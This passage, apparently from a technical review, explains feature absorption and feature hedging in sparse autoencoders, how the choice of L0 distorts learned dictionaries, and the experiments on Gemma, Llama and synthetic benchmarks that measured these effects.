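Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so only the sparsity term can make training favor one over the other. Chanin and colleagues tested which one training produces, using an SAE with four latents and artificial activations built from four features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. The parent feature was present in 25 percent of inputs. The child was present in 5 percent, and only when the parent was too.

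With one latent per feature, the pair adds 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to the average L0. With absorption, the parent latent fires only on the 20 percent of inputs that have the parent feature without the child, so the pair adds 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. L1 also falls, from 0.30 to 0.27. As in Till's argument about composition, a latent that covers both features with a decoder direction of length 1 needs a weight of 1.41, so the pair's L1 is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27.

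The trained SAE learned the dictionary with the exception. When all four features occurred independently, it recovered all of them. When the child depended on the parent, the parent latent stopped firing on inputs that contained the child, while the latents for the other two features remained correct. Sparsity led to the wrong dictionary even though the features were few, linear and at right angles, which are about the best conditions an SAE could have.

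Chanin and colleagues also prove that the incentive is general. Let f₁ be the parent's direction, f₂ the child's, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent's encoder row is f₁ − δf₂ and the child's decoder direction is f₂ + δf₁. The parent's decoder direction stays at f₁ and the child's encoder row at f₂. On an input with both features, the parent latent has weight 1 − δ and the child latent has weight 1, so the reconstruction is

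(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

This is exact for every δ. The expected L1 of the pair is

P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(parent only),

which falls as δ rises, provided the two features ever occur together. With the toy model's figures it is 0.30 − 0.05δ. That ends at 0.25 instead of 0.27 because the proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1. Keeping its length at 1 replaces 2 − δ by 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls all the way, from 2 to 1.41. The proof only compares dictionaries of this one form, so it shows that the loss slopes towards absorption but not that every training run gets there.

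This saving adds no reconstruction error, so even a very weak penalty favours it. Losing the specific concepts instead requires a stronger penalty. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for that second case, in which a family such as apple, banana and pear collapses into a single "fruit" direction. If k of the children are active at once, replacing their k latents with one reduces an L0 penalty of strength λ by λ(k − 1). It also loses what is particular to each child, which adds α²k to the error if each particular part has size α. The collapse therefore lowers the total loss only if λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.375 for three children and α = 0.5.

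### Partial absorption

Absorption can be partial when features vary in strength, as real features do. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, the child latent still carried the parent's direction in a fixed proportion, and the parent latent supplied any remainder. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1. At a parent strength of 0.90 it fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire at all. In another test, 5 percent of the child's occurrences came without the parent. When both were present, the parent latent fired more weakly, at 0.67, but did not miss the case.

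Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. The data had twelve features, and the stated probabilities imply that an average input contained 2.14 of them, while k was 2. Absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is below k. A TopK or BatchTopK SAE gains nothing from using fewer latents than k allows, so what encourages absorption here is that k is smaller than the number of latents needed without it. In a language model, k is presumably always too small in this sense, since more active latents nearly always improve the reconstruction.

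### The first-letter task

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept whose every instance they could check, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word's token. They then trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that detects the letter from the activation along one direction. They used 80 percent of the words for training and the rest for testing.

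They then examined Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for this model, using versions with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out clearly. They measured the latent's precision (the share of the words it fires on that start with the letter), its recall (the share of the words starting with the letter that it fires on) and F1, which combines the two and is high only if both are high.

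No SAE matched the probes. At low L0 the latents had high precision and low recall, so they were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At high L0 they had low precision and high recall. F1 was highest in between, at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues caution against calling any of these values optimal, because the best L0 differed by letter and was the lowest available for rare letters like Z.

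### Latents 6510 and 1085

Low recall alone doesn't show absorption, since a latent might just be a poor detector. The word "short" is one case where poor detection is ruled out. In an SAE for layer 3 with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Instead, latent 1085 fires, as it does on variants such as "SHORT".

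Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short", latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Chanin and colleagues used two ablations to check that the model uses this part of the latent. An ablation sets a latent to zero and records how the output changes. Here the output was the margin between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that the SAE itself did not disturb the model. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the margin by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated what was left, the effect disappeared, so it had come from the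 "starts with S" part of the latent and not from anything else about the word "short".

### Counting splits and absorptions

A letter can also have more than one legitimate latent. In one layer-0 SAE, latent 7112 fires on lowercase l and latent 7657 on capital L, which is ordinary feature splitting. To count such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained k-sparse probes, classifiers that may use only k latents, increasing k by one each time. If another latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of the split. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, while for N no additional latent made much difference. The average number of splits per letter rose as L0 fell.

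The absorption measure starts from the latents that this procedure selects. It collects the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires, up to 200 per letter, and estimates the ablation effect of every other latent on them. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. Then

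absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly.

The absorption rate rose as L0 fell and as the dictionary grew wider. It varied widely between letters, with no clear pattern by layer. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption in all of these SAEs, including the TopK SAEs trained on Llama.

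Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples by hand, and they say a required lead anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0 would work as well as 1.0. The measure probably undercounts, because it ignores words on which the general latent fires weakly and words on which several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of 26. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating a latent at the word changes nothing.

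### Why this matters for monitoring

Someone who wanted to use latent 6510 as a detector would probably first check the words on which it fires most strongly, and these would all start with S. Neither those words nor the latent's precision would reveal the cases it misses. Only recall does, and measuring recall requires a list of all the cases the latent should catch. Such a list is easy to make for spelling, but it may not exist for deception or bias, the applications Chanin and colleagues worry about. Nobody has shown that a latent for deception has gaps of this kind, but its strongest examples would look the same whether or not it did.

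The misses are also systematic. A latent that doesn't fire on "short" will miss the word in most contexts where it appears, whereas a detector that misses a tenth of cases at random will catch most cases that recur.

The problem affects control as well as detection. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for a different letter. With the best SAEs this worked well on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. The method worked best at an L0 of about 75 to 150, and it worked better with the narrower dictionary, so the sparsest latents were not the most useful here.

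Absorption leaves the code as a whole faithful, in the sense that anyone who sees that the "short" latent is active can infer the first letter. But this requires knowing which latents have absorbed the letter, and there can be many of them. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted about 79 per letter in one SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40. Many of these latents represent a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause", and nobody can infer the first letter from a label like "home in several languages".

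### What happens as L0 rises

Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated the first-letter task on 36 SAEs from SAEBench, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They tested almost 169,000 tokens and replaced the ablation with a test from SAEBench, introduced by Karvonen and colleagues, that takes less compute. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, this test measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, so it also works in late layers. A word counts as absorbed if the general latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40 percent of the activation's component in that direction.

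TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents had an average absorption rate of 22 to 32 percent at an L0 of 20 to 40. The rate was at most 2.4 percent in every TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more. But raising L0 brought a different problem, as three of the 65,000-latent SAEs show.

| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a letter's main latent fires when a more specific one does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
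| Precision of the main latent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 of the main latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Letters for which it fires on at least half the words | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 640, absorption is gone, but the latent for one letter also fires on most words that start with one of about eight other letters. The middle of these three SAEs has the best detectors, but its F1 is only 0.55.

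A low absorption rate can also be misleading. The rate never exceeded 7.8 percent in ReLU SAEs, but those with an L0 below about 50 often had no latent that covered a whole letter, so there was nothing to absorb, and their latents still missed words. For each letter, Zhang, Lin and colleagues took the most specific latent that fired on at least 70 percent of the letter's words. They found that absorption explained only 19 percent of these latents' misses across all 36 SAEs. Some of the other misses were Indonesian verbs whose first letter the model represents only weakly. In the wider TopK SAEs with an L0 of 80 or less, where absorption was common, it explained 50 to 71 percent of the misses.

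### Is the specific concept really a child?

The toy model assumes that the child never occurs without the parent. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents, and about half of the tokens these latents fired on did not start with the relevant letter. In one SAE, the main latent for S missed 682 test words, and another latent had absorbed 306 of them. That latent fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56 percent of its tokens start with S.

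They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. They report that none of the absorbing latents fires mainly on tokens where the general latent also fires. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because absorption by definition means the general latent doesn't fire on the shared tokens, so the result would be the same even if one concept fully contained the other. The tokens outside the letter are better evidence, because they are identified by spelling and not by which latents fire. So the simple derivation explains why a sparse code would merge the two directions, but it leaves out much of what happens in a real SAE, since in the toy model a child that appeared without its parent only 5 percent of the time was enough to keep the parent latent firing.

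### Other concepts and a disputed measure

For a long time nearly all the evidence for absorption came from spelling, and new designs, such as Cao and colleagues' tree-structured SAE, are still scored on the first-letter task. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports absorption outside spelling too, in a test on ten families of concepts in GPT-2. Each family has 4 to 16 members, and the general concept is membership of the family. In TopK SAEs with 24,576 latents, the general latents failed to fire and another latent fired in their place in 27 percent of cases at an L0 of 60 and in 21 percent at 240.

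Their results fit less well with the claim that lower L0 means more absorption. A second score, which also counts cases where the general latents fire but contribute too little, rose with L0, from 49 to 54 percent for TopK and from 49 to 66 percent for BatchTopK. This might only mean that when more latents are active, more of them happen to overlap with the probe's direction. But in BatchTopK SAEs even the strict score for first letters rose, from 15 percent at an L0 of 60 to 28 percent at 240. Training runs sometimes differed widely, and an L0 of 60 is not very low, so these results do not overturn the pattern in Gemma. They do show that raising L0 does not reliably reduce absorption.

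Jakub Dvořák questions the SAEBench measure in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a blog post with public code. Dvořák tested Gemma Scope on first letters and confirmed the original trend, with absorption falling from 12.7 percent at an L0 of 22 to 1.0 percent at 445. Dvořák then applied both measures to a different property, whether a word is capitalised. A version of the SAEBench measure reported absorption in 12 percent of 130 candidate tokens, compared with 3 percent for random directions. The ablation measure found none among 727 candidates in Gemma 2 2B and none among 273 in the larger Gemma 2 9B, although the larger model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91 percent of the time.

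So a latent can contribute to a concept's direction without the model relying on it for the answer, and the SAEBench measure would still count it. This is a good reason to be cautious about treating that measure as evidence of what the network uses. It gives less reason to doubt absorption in spelling, where the two ablations on "short" directly tested what the model uses. A zero from the ablation measure also doesn't mean that the general latent catches every case, because the measure only detects absorption when a single latent is the dominant substitute. Dvořák suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents, which the measure would miss. Dvořák acknowledges that the disagreement rests on one property and one family of models.

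### Would tying the weights fix it?

In the table for "sun" and "short", each latent's encoder row differs from its decoder direction. An SAE with tied weights has to use the same vector for both, so it can't learn that solution. In the toy model, tying the weights removes absorption, and the SAE recovers the true features. This happens both when the features are at right angles and when ten of them share nine dimensions, although the reconstruction is no longer exact in the second case.

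Tying the encoder to the decoder hasn't settled the matter, partly because it loses accuracy. A separate encoder can correct some of the interference that led the crude tied encoder to the wrong weights in the earlier example with four latents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports tying the weights anyway, partly to prevent absorption, even though this may make reconstruction worse. Widely used SAEs are far from tied. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity between encoder and decoder of about 0.8 for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B, and well below that for a similar collection on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the difference between encoder and decoder may usefully correct interference and some may reflect absorption, but the similarity alone can't distinguish them.

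Tied SAEs can also mix features in other ways. *Feature Hedging* (2025) analyses a tied SAE with one latent and two features, a parent and its child. The loss has only one minimum, where the latent's direction lies between the parent feature and the sum of the parent and child.

In a TopK SAE, tying may not prevent absorption. Suppose k is 1 and two tied latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). On "sun", their values before TopK selection are 1 and 0.71, so only the first fires. On "short", the values are 1 and 1.41, so only the second fires. Both reconstructions are exact, but the first latent, which represents "starts with S", misses "short" again, this time because the second has a higher value.

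Something similar happens in trained TopK SAEs, though their weights are not tied. Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked at tokens on which a specific latent fired and the letter's main latent did not. With k = 20, the main latent's reading was positive on 85 to 96 percent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent, so it usually detected the letter but was left out because other latents had higher readings. At k = 80 and above, it typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th, so a slightly larger k would not have included it.

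## What happens when fewer units may fire than the input needs?

In the simplest examples of absorption, the SAE reconstructed every input exactly, and only the sparsity goal favoured the wrong dictionary. But when an input contains more features than the number of latents the SAE may use, some error is unavoidable, and the reconstruction goal can also favour a wrong dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features and varied L0. When an SAE's L0 was lower than the average number of features present in an input, which they call the true L0, its latents mixed in parts of correlated features instead of each matching a single feature. This is called feature hedging, and it also happens when the dictionary has too few latents.

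### Five features and an L0 of 1.8

The smallest experiment had five features at right angles to each other, each present in 40 percent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated to one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered L0 to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because its L0 is an average. They started this run from the correct dictionary, so that a bad starting point couldn't explain any errors. Training still moved away from that dictionary. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but none of one another's features.

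When feature 0 instead tended to be absent while the others were present, the same latents included a negative component of it. Without correlation, the latents did not mix features. A stronger correlation or a lower L0 made the mixing worse, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. Letting the features overlap slightly, as they do in superposition, made the results noisier but did not change the pattern.

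With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE has to leave out about a tenth of the features present. Suppose it leaves out feature 0 on an input that also contains feature 1. If latent 1 points slightly towards feature 0, it restores part of feature 0.

The negative parts probably come from the decoder's constants, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction. The constants can supply the missing part of feature 0 at its average level. If feature 0 is less likely when feature 1 is present, this average is too high whenever latent 1 fires, and a negative part in latent 1 corrects it. *Feature Hedging* reports that the constants did supply a missing feature in an SAE with one latent and two independent features. The latent learned the more frequent feature, and the constants learned the direction of the other one with a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency.

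Negative parts could be common in language models, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that has a negative part for Harry Potter. They suspect that such mixtures help explain why steering a model with SAE latents often works poorly.

### Why the correct dictionary has the larger error

A larger experiment used 50 features with randomly chosen correlations. Some features were present in about a third of inputs and others in one in twenty, and the true L0 was 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it learned every feature. When its L0 was 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst.

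Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the true features, with the same L0 of 5, and compared it with the trained SAE on 100,000 inputs. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct one had 4.88. The correct SAE's error is about what one would expect, since it has to leave out six features of strength close to 1. The trained SAE's mixed latents avoid almost half of that error.

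They also proved that this isn't an accident of one training run. In the proof, they start with the correct dictionary and tilt the latent for feature A slightly towards feature B. The table shows the effect of a tilt of 0.1 when both features have strength 1.

| Input | Error before the tilt | Error after the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| A and B present, only A's latent fires | 1 | 0.80 |
| A and B present, both latents fire | 0 | 0.02 |
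| Only A present | 0 | 0.01 |

This tilt lowers the average error if the SAE leaves out B on at least a tenth of the inputs where A's latent fires. A smaller tilt helps even if that happens less often, because the error it removes shrinks in proportion to the tilt, while the error it adds shrinks with the tilt's square. So if some inputs contain more than k features, an arbitrarily small change to the correct dictionary can lower the error, and training that started there would move away from it.

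The theorem covers a TopK SAE with tied weights and no constants, and assumes that the features are at right angles. It predicts that if two features sometimes occur together and one is left out, the tilt is positive, whether or not the features are correlated. This doesn't match the five-feature experiment, where uncorrelated features did not mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the correlation determines the sign, but the quantity in their proof is a product of two positive strengths and can't be negative. The constants are again the likely reason that the theorem and the experiment differ. The theorem shows that the correct dictionary is unstable in a simple SAE, but the evidence for the role of correlation comes from the experiments.

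Feature composition can also reduce the error. In the paper's smallest worked example, only one latent may fire, feature A occurs alone in 40 percent of inputs, and A and B occur together in another 40 percent. Hedging, which mixes some of B into A's latent, reduces the average error from 0.4 to 0.154. But this calculation keeps the other latent fixed at B, where it never fires. If that latent instead pointed halfway between A and B, it could represent the two together while the first represented A alone, and the error would be zero. An L0 that is too low can therefore produce composed latents as well as hedging.

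### A perfect SAE would lose the comparison

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the usual test of SAE designs, the sparsity–reconstruction curve, to the 50-feature data. They kept the correct SAE's encoder and decoder fixed, varied only how many of its latents could fire, and compared its reconstruction error with that of SAEs trained at each L0. Below the true L0 of 11, the trained SAEs had lower error. A training method that always found the true features would therefore score worse on this test than existing methods at those L0s.

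In the blog post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, the latents of an SAE trained at an L0 of 1 had almost no relation to the features, and each mixed many of them. This SAE still reconstructed its input much better than the correct SAE. Lowering L0 changes the latents' directions as well as how many fire, so each L0 leads to a different dictionary. The post traces the mistake to overlooking this.

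Poor reconstruction can still mean that an SAE has missed features. The result also applies only when the SAE's L0 is below the true L0. At or above the true L0, the correct dictionary can use a latent for every feature present, so it has no built-in disadvantage. Nobody knows the true L0 for a real language model, so a researcher who sees one SAE design's curve above another's can't tell whether the better design found more features or just hedged more effectively.

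### Too many active units

An L0 that is too high also does damage, but of a different kind. In the 50-feature experiment, where the true L0 was 11, an SAE with an L0 of 18 mixed some features together but still learned many correctly. The blog post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a similar test with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed the feature that was correlated with all the others into their latents. At 6, a few latents were slightly wrong, with no consistent pattern, and at 8 most were badly wrong. L0s of 18 and 8 are both roughly 60% above the true values, so the harm from the same relative excess seems to vary with the data.

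The post suggests that with more latents than needed, several dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, and training may produce any of them. The rotated cat and car directions posed the same problem, and only sparsity could identify the right pair. In the 20-feature test, a high L0 mostly harmed the latents for rare features, while a low L0 mostly harmed those for frequent ones.

Training on both errors together can make the two problems cancel out. The post trained an SAE on the sum of the error with 4 active latents and the error with 8, neither of which was the right number. Some hedging remained when the two errors had equal weight, but the SAE recovered all the features when the error for 8 had 20 times as much weight.

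A larger k had a milder effect on other synthetic data. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports a test in which TopK SAEs recovered all the features at k = 32 and about 93 percent at k = 64.

It also seems easier to recover from a high L0 than from a low one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-feature data and moved L0 gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then kept it there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the second SAE was stuck in a local minimum, because a low L0 rewards wrong latents in a way that a high L0 does not. The last 5,000 steps may be too few to distinguish an SAE that is stuck from one that recovers slowly, but the result is a reason to start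 training with L0 too high rather than too low.

### Measuring overlap in the decoder

To detect mixing in a language model's SAE, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of it in the SAE itself. If many latents contain a part of the same feature, their decoder directions become more similar. They therefore measure the average overlap between all pairs of latents:

c_dec = 2/(h(h − 1)) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

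Here h is the number of latents, dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and the sum runs over every pair once. Suppose two latents represent features at right angles, but each also contains a component of size 0.3 along the same third feature. Their cosine is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. Because the measure uses absolute values, negative components also raise it.

In the 50-feature experiment, c_dec was lowest at the true L0, and it was lowest at roughly the true L0 when the features had to share 40 dimensions and therefore overlapped. JumpReLU SAEs gave similar results. Their L0 also stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths, so this design may be less sensitive to the choice of penalty strength.

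### An L0 of about 200

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. As in the toy model, c_dec rose steeply when L0 was very low. The point just before this rise, which they call the elbow, was at an L0 of about 200 in both models. They also tested the SAEs with k-sparse probes on more than 100 tasks, and the probes performed best at about the same L0.

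Most public SAEs are sparser than this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of those listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, have an L0 below 100. They estimate that it should be 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Joseph Bloom had earlier suggested that the true L0 might be very high, in a comment on *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (Burget, 2024). He was responding to a rule of thumb that put L0 at 20 to 100 for most models.

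The agreement between the elbow and the probes is encouraging, but it's weaker evidence than the toy experiments. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, while the curve for layer 5 of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend c_dec for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, not for finding an exact optimum. For JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12, the minimum was at an L0 of about 250 to 300, and the elbow again matched the probes better than the minimum did. But in the toy model the minimum marked the true L0, so the justification for using the elbow instead comes from the probes.

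The probes could also peak near an L0 of 200 because absorption tends to decrease as L0 rises, which would improve detection even if hedging stayed the same. The first-letter tests give mixed support for a peak near 200. The best detectors had an L0 of 160 among the three TopK SAEs compared earlier, but 25 to 100 in Gemma Scope.

### Too few latents in the dictionary

An SAE can also hedge because it has no latent for some features, no matter how many latents may fire. *Feature Hedging* shows this with one latent and two features. The second feature occurs only alongside the first, in a fifth of the inputs that contain the first. The latent learned the first feature plus about a quarter as much of the second. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often.

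The sparsity penalty did help when the second feature could also occur alone but was more likely to occur with the first. A latent that mixes the two features then also fires on inputs that contain only the second, which the penalty discourages. With a strong penalty, the latent learned the first feature correctly. A sparsity penalty can therefore sometimes prevent hedging, but it did not when the features were negatively correlated.

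| | Absorption | Hedging from a narrow dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| What training gains | A sparser code | A smaller reconstruction error |
| What goes wrong | The general latent's encoder and the specific latent's decoder | The same latent's encoder and decoder, in the same way |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Makes it worse | Makes it better |

To measure hedging in a language model, *Feature Hedging* adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. The paper measures how much the old latents' decoder directions change along the new latents' directions, and subtracts the change expected along 64 random directions. It also trains a copy of the SAE without the new latents on the same text, to exclude changes caused by the extra training alone.

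In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536. In one example, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an attribute used mostly in such links.

A very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than a narrow dictionary did. The measure may miss much of the hedging that a low L0 causes, because adding latents doesn't let more of them fire at once. This could explain why the result seems to conflict with the importance that *Sparse but Wrong* gives to L0.

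Zhang and colleagues looked for hedging in another way and found little. For each of 50 families of words, they took the latent that fired most often in an SAE for Pythia-160m, a small language model, and compared its encoder and decoder directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.94, which they took to mean that the latents were clean. But hedging affects the encoder and decoder alike, so a hedged latent could have just as high a cosine similarity.

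### Is there one true L0?

The best L0 depends on the SAE as well as on the network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. An SAE that small does best to represent the 25 most frequent features. On average, 7.6 of those are present at a time, compared with 11 of the full 50. The latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, although they still contained parts of the other features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar result in *SynthSAEBench*, where the dictionary has a quarter as many latents as there are features. An L0 of 25 suited most designs, although 34 features are present on average. An elbow at 200 is therefore at most the right L0 for a dictionary of that size, and doesn't show that Gemma has about 200 features active at a time. A wider dictionary would probably need a higher L0.

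Inputs also differ in how many features they contain. The theorem applies whenever any input has more than k features, so in a TopK SAE it applies even if k equals the true L0. If the five features in the small experiment had been independent, 32 percent of inputs would have contained three or more. BatchTopK reduces this problem by using more latents on some inputs than on others. *SoftSAE* (2026) introduces an SAE that learns how many latents to use on each input. The number closely followed the complexity of the text or image, as one would expect if no single number were right for all inputs.

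The same average L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly activations from layer 12 of Gemma pointed along each latent's decoder direction. When latents are clean, most of these values should be close to zero. The values were widely spread at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much less so at 200. At 750, the values near zero were grouped even more tightly, but a second group of large values appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs can set a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why they did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on the probing tasks at high L0.

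It is unclear whether a language model has a definite number of active features at all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that features are linear directions and point out that SAEs fail even under this favourable assumption. That is a good argument that a low L0 can cause harm, but it doesn't show that a real network has a correct L0. When a reader of *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked about a nearly endless series of ever rarer features, the reply was that hopefully only a few would be active on any one input.

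Even if the features are linear, their directions may overlap in ways that the toy models leave out. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries learned from language-model activations have highly similar directions because features are strongly correlated in context. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that small nonlinear networks can arrange correlated features so that their overlap helps reconstruction. If language models do the same, the correct dictionary would have a high c_dec, and a dictionary with a lower c_dec would not necessarily be closer to the correct one. The toy test with 50 features in 40 dimensions doesn't settle this, because the overlaps there did not follow the correlations.

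Large overlaps also make the number of active features harder to define, because an activation may then have more than one sparse code, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. If those codes have different numbers of active features, the activation alone doesn't determine which number is correct.

### What a higher L0 costs

Some evidence points the other way. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents that fire on a text still fire when it is reworded without changing its meaning. The study trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. Rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, became less likely to still fire after rewording as k rose.

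| k | Chance that a rare latent still fires |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

Reconstruction improved over the same range, and dictionary size made almost no difference to the chance of still firing. Common latents were much more stable. According to Huang and colleagues, this is because rare latents often only just make it into the top k, so a small change in wording can push them out. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94 percent stopped firing after the rewording, compared with 0.6 percent of those furthest from it.

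This weakens the case for always raising k, but it doesn't show that the sparser SAEs had the better dictionary. A latent can fire reliably and still mix several features, and some rare latents may represent the exact wording that a paraphrase changes. The rare latents at k = 128 may also represent different concepts from those at k = 32, because a latent that fires rarely at k = 128 might hardly ever fire at k = 32. These SAEs trained on 10 million tokens, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 500 million for their main experiments on language models, so longer training might change the result.

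## Does good reconstruction from few units show that real features were found?

Researchers who compare SAEs by their sparsity–reconstruction curves assume that if a few latents rebuild an activation well, they must be the right ones, because a few wrong directions are unlikely to add up to the right vector. In the small toy models with a true L0 of 2 or 11, which had at most 50 features, SAEs found the right features when their own L0 matched the true one. In two 2026 tests with thousands of features, a well-chosen L0 was not enough for SAEs to find the right ones.

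### A test with 16,384 known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, a test bed of artificial activations. Each activation has 768 dimensions and contains 34 features on average. The most common feature has a base probability of 40 percent, and the rarest about one in 2,000. Most of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees of parents and children. Two children of the same parent never occur together, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. The features are also randomly correlated.

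The features are exactly linear, as SAEs assume. The dictionaries are too narrow, with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably are too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs at each.

They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. They also used two measures of whether the SAE had found the features:

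- The direction match pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs.
- The firing accuracy treats each latent as a detector for the feature its direction most resembles, and averages the F1 scores.

Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation using only the first 128, 512 or 2,048 latents of the dictionary, had the best direction match and firing accuracy despite reconstructing poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed best but scored poorly on both feature measures. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had similar results. Someone who chose a design by its sparsity–reconstruction curve would therefore have picked one with worse features.

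No design came near perfect detection at any L0. The best F1 was about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The labels give those classifiers an advantage, but their success shows that the information needed for better detection was available. As on the first-letter task, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. At the lowest L0, 15, many latents in the Matryoshka SAEs and some in the BatchTopK SAEs almost never fired.

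### How Matching Pursuit reconstructs more and learns less

An ordinary SAE computes all its latent weights at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains, k times in all. If r is the remainder and d the chosen direction, each step replaces r by

r − (d · r)d.

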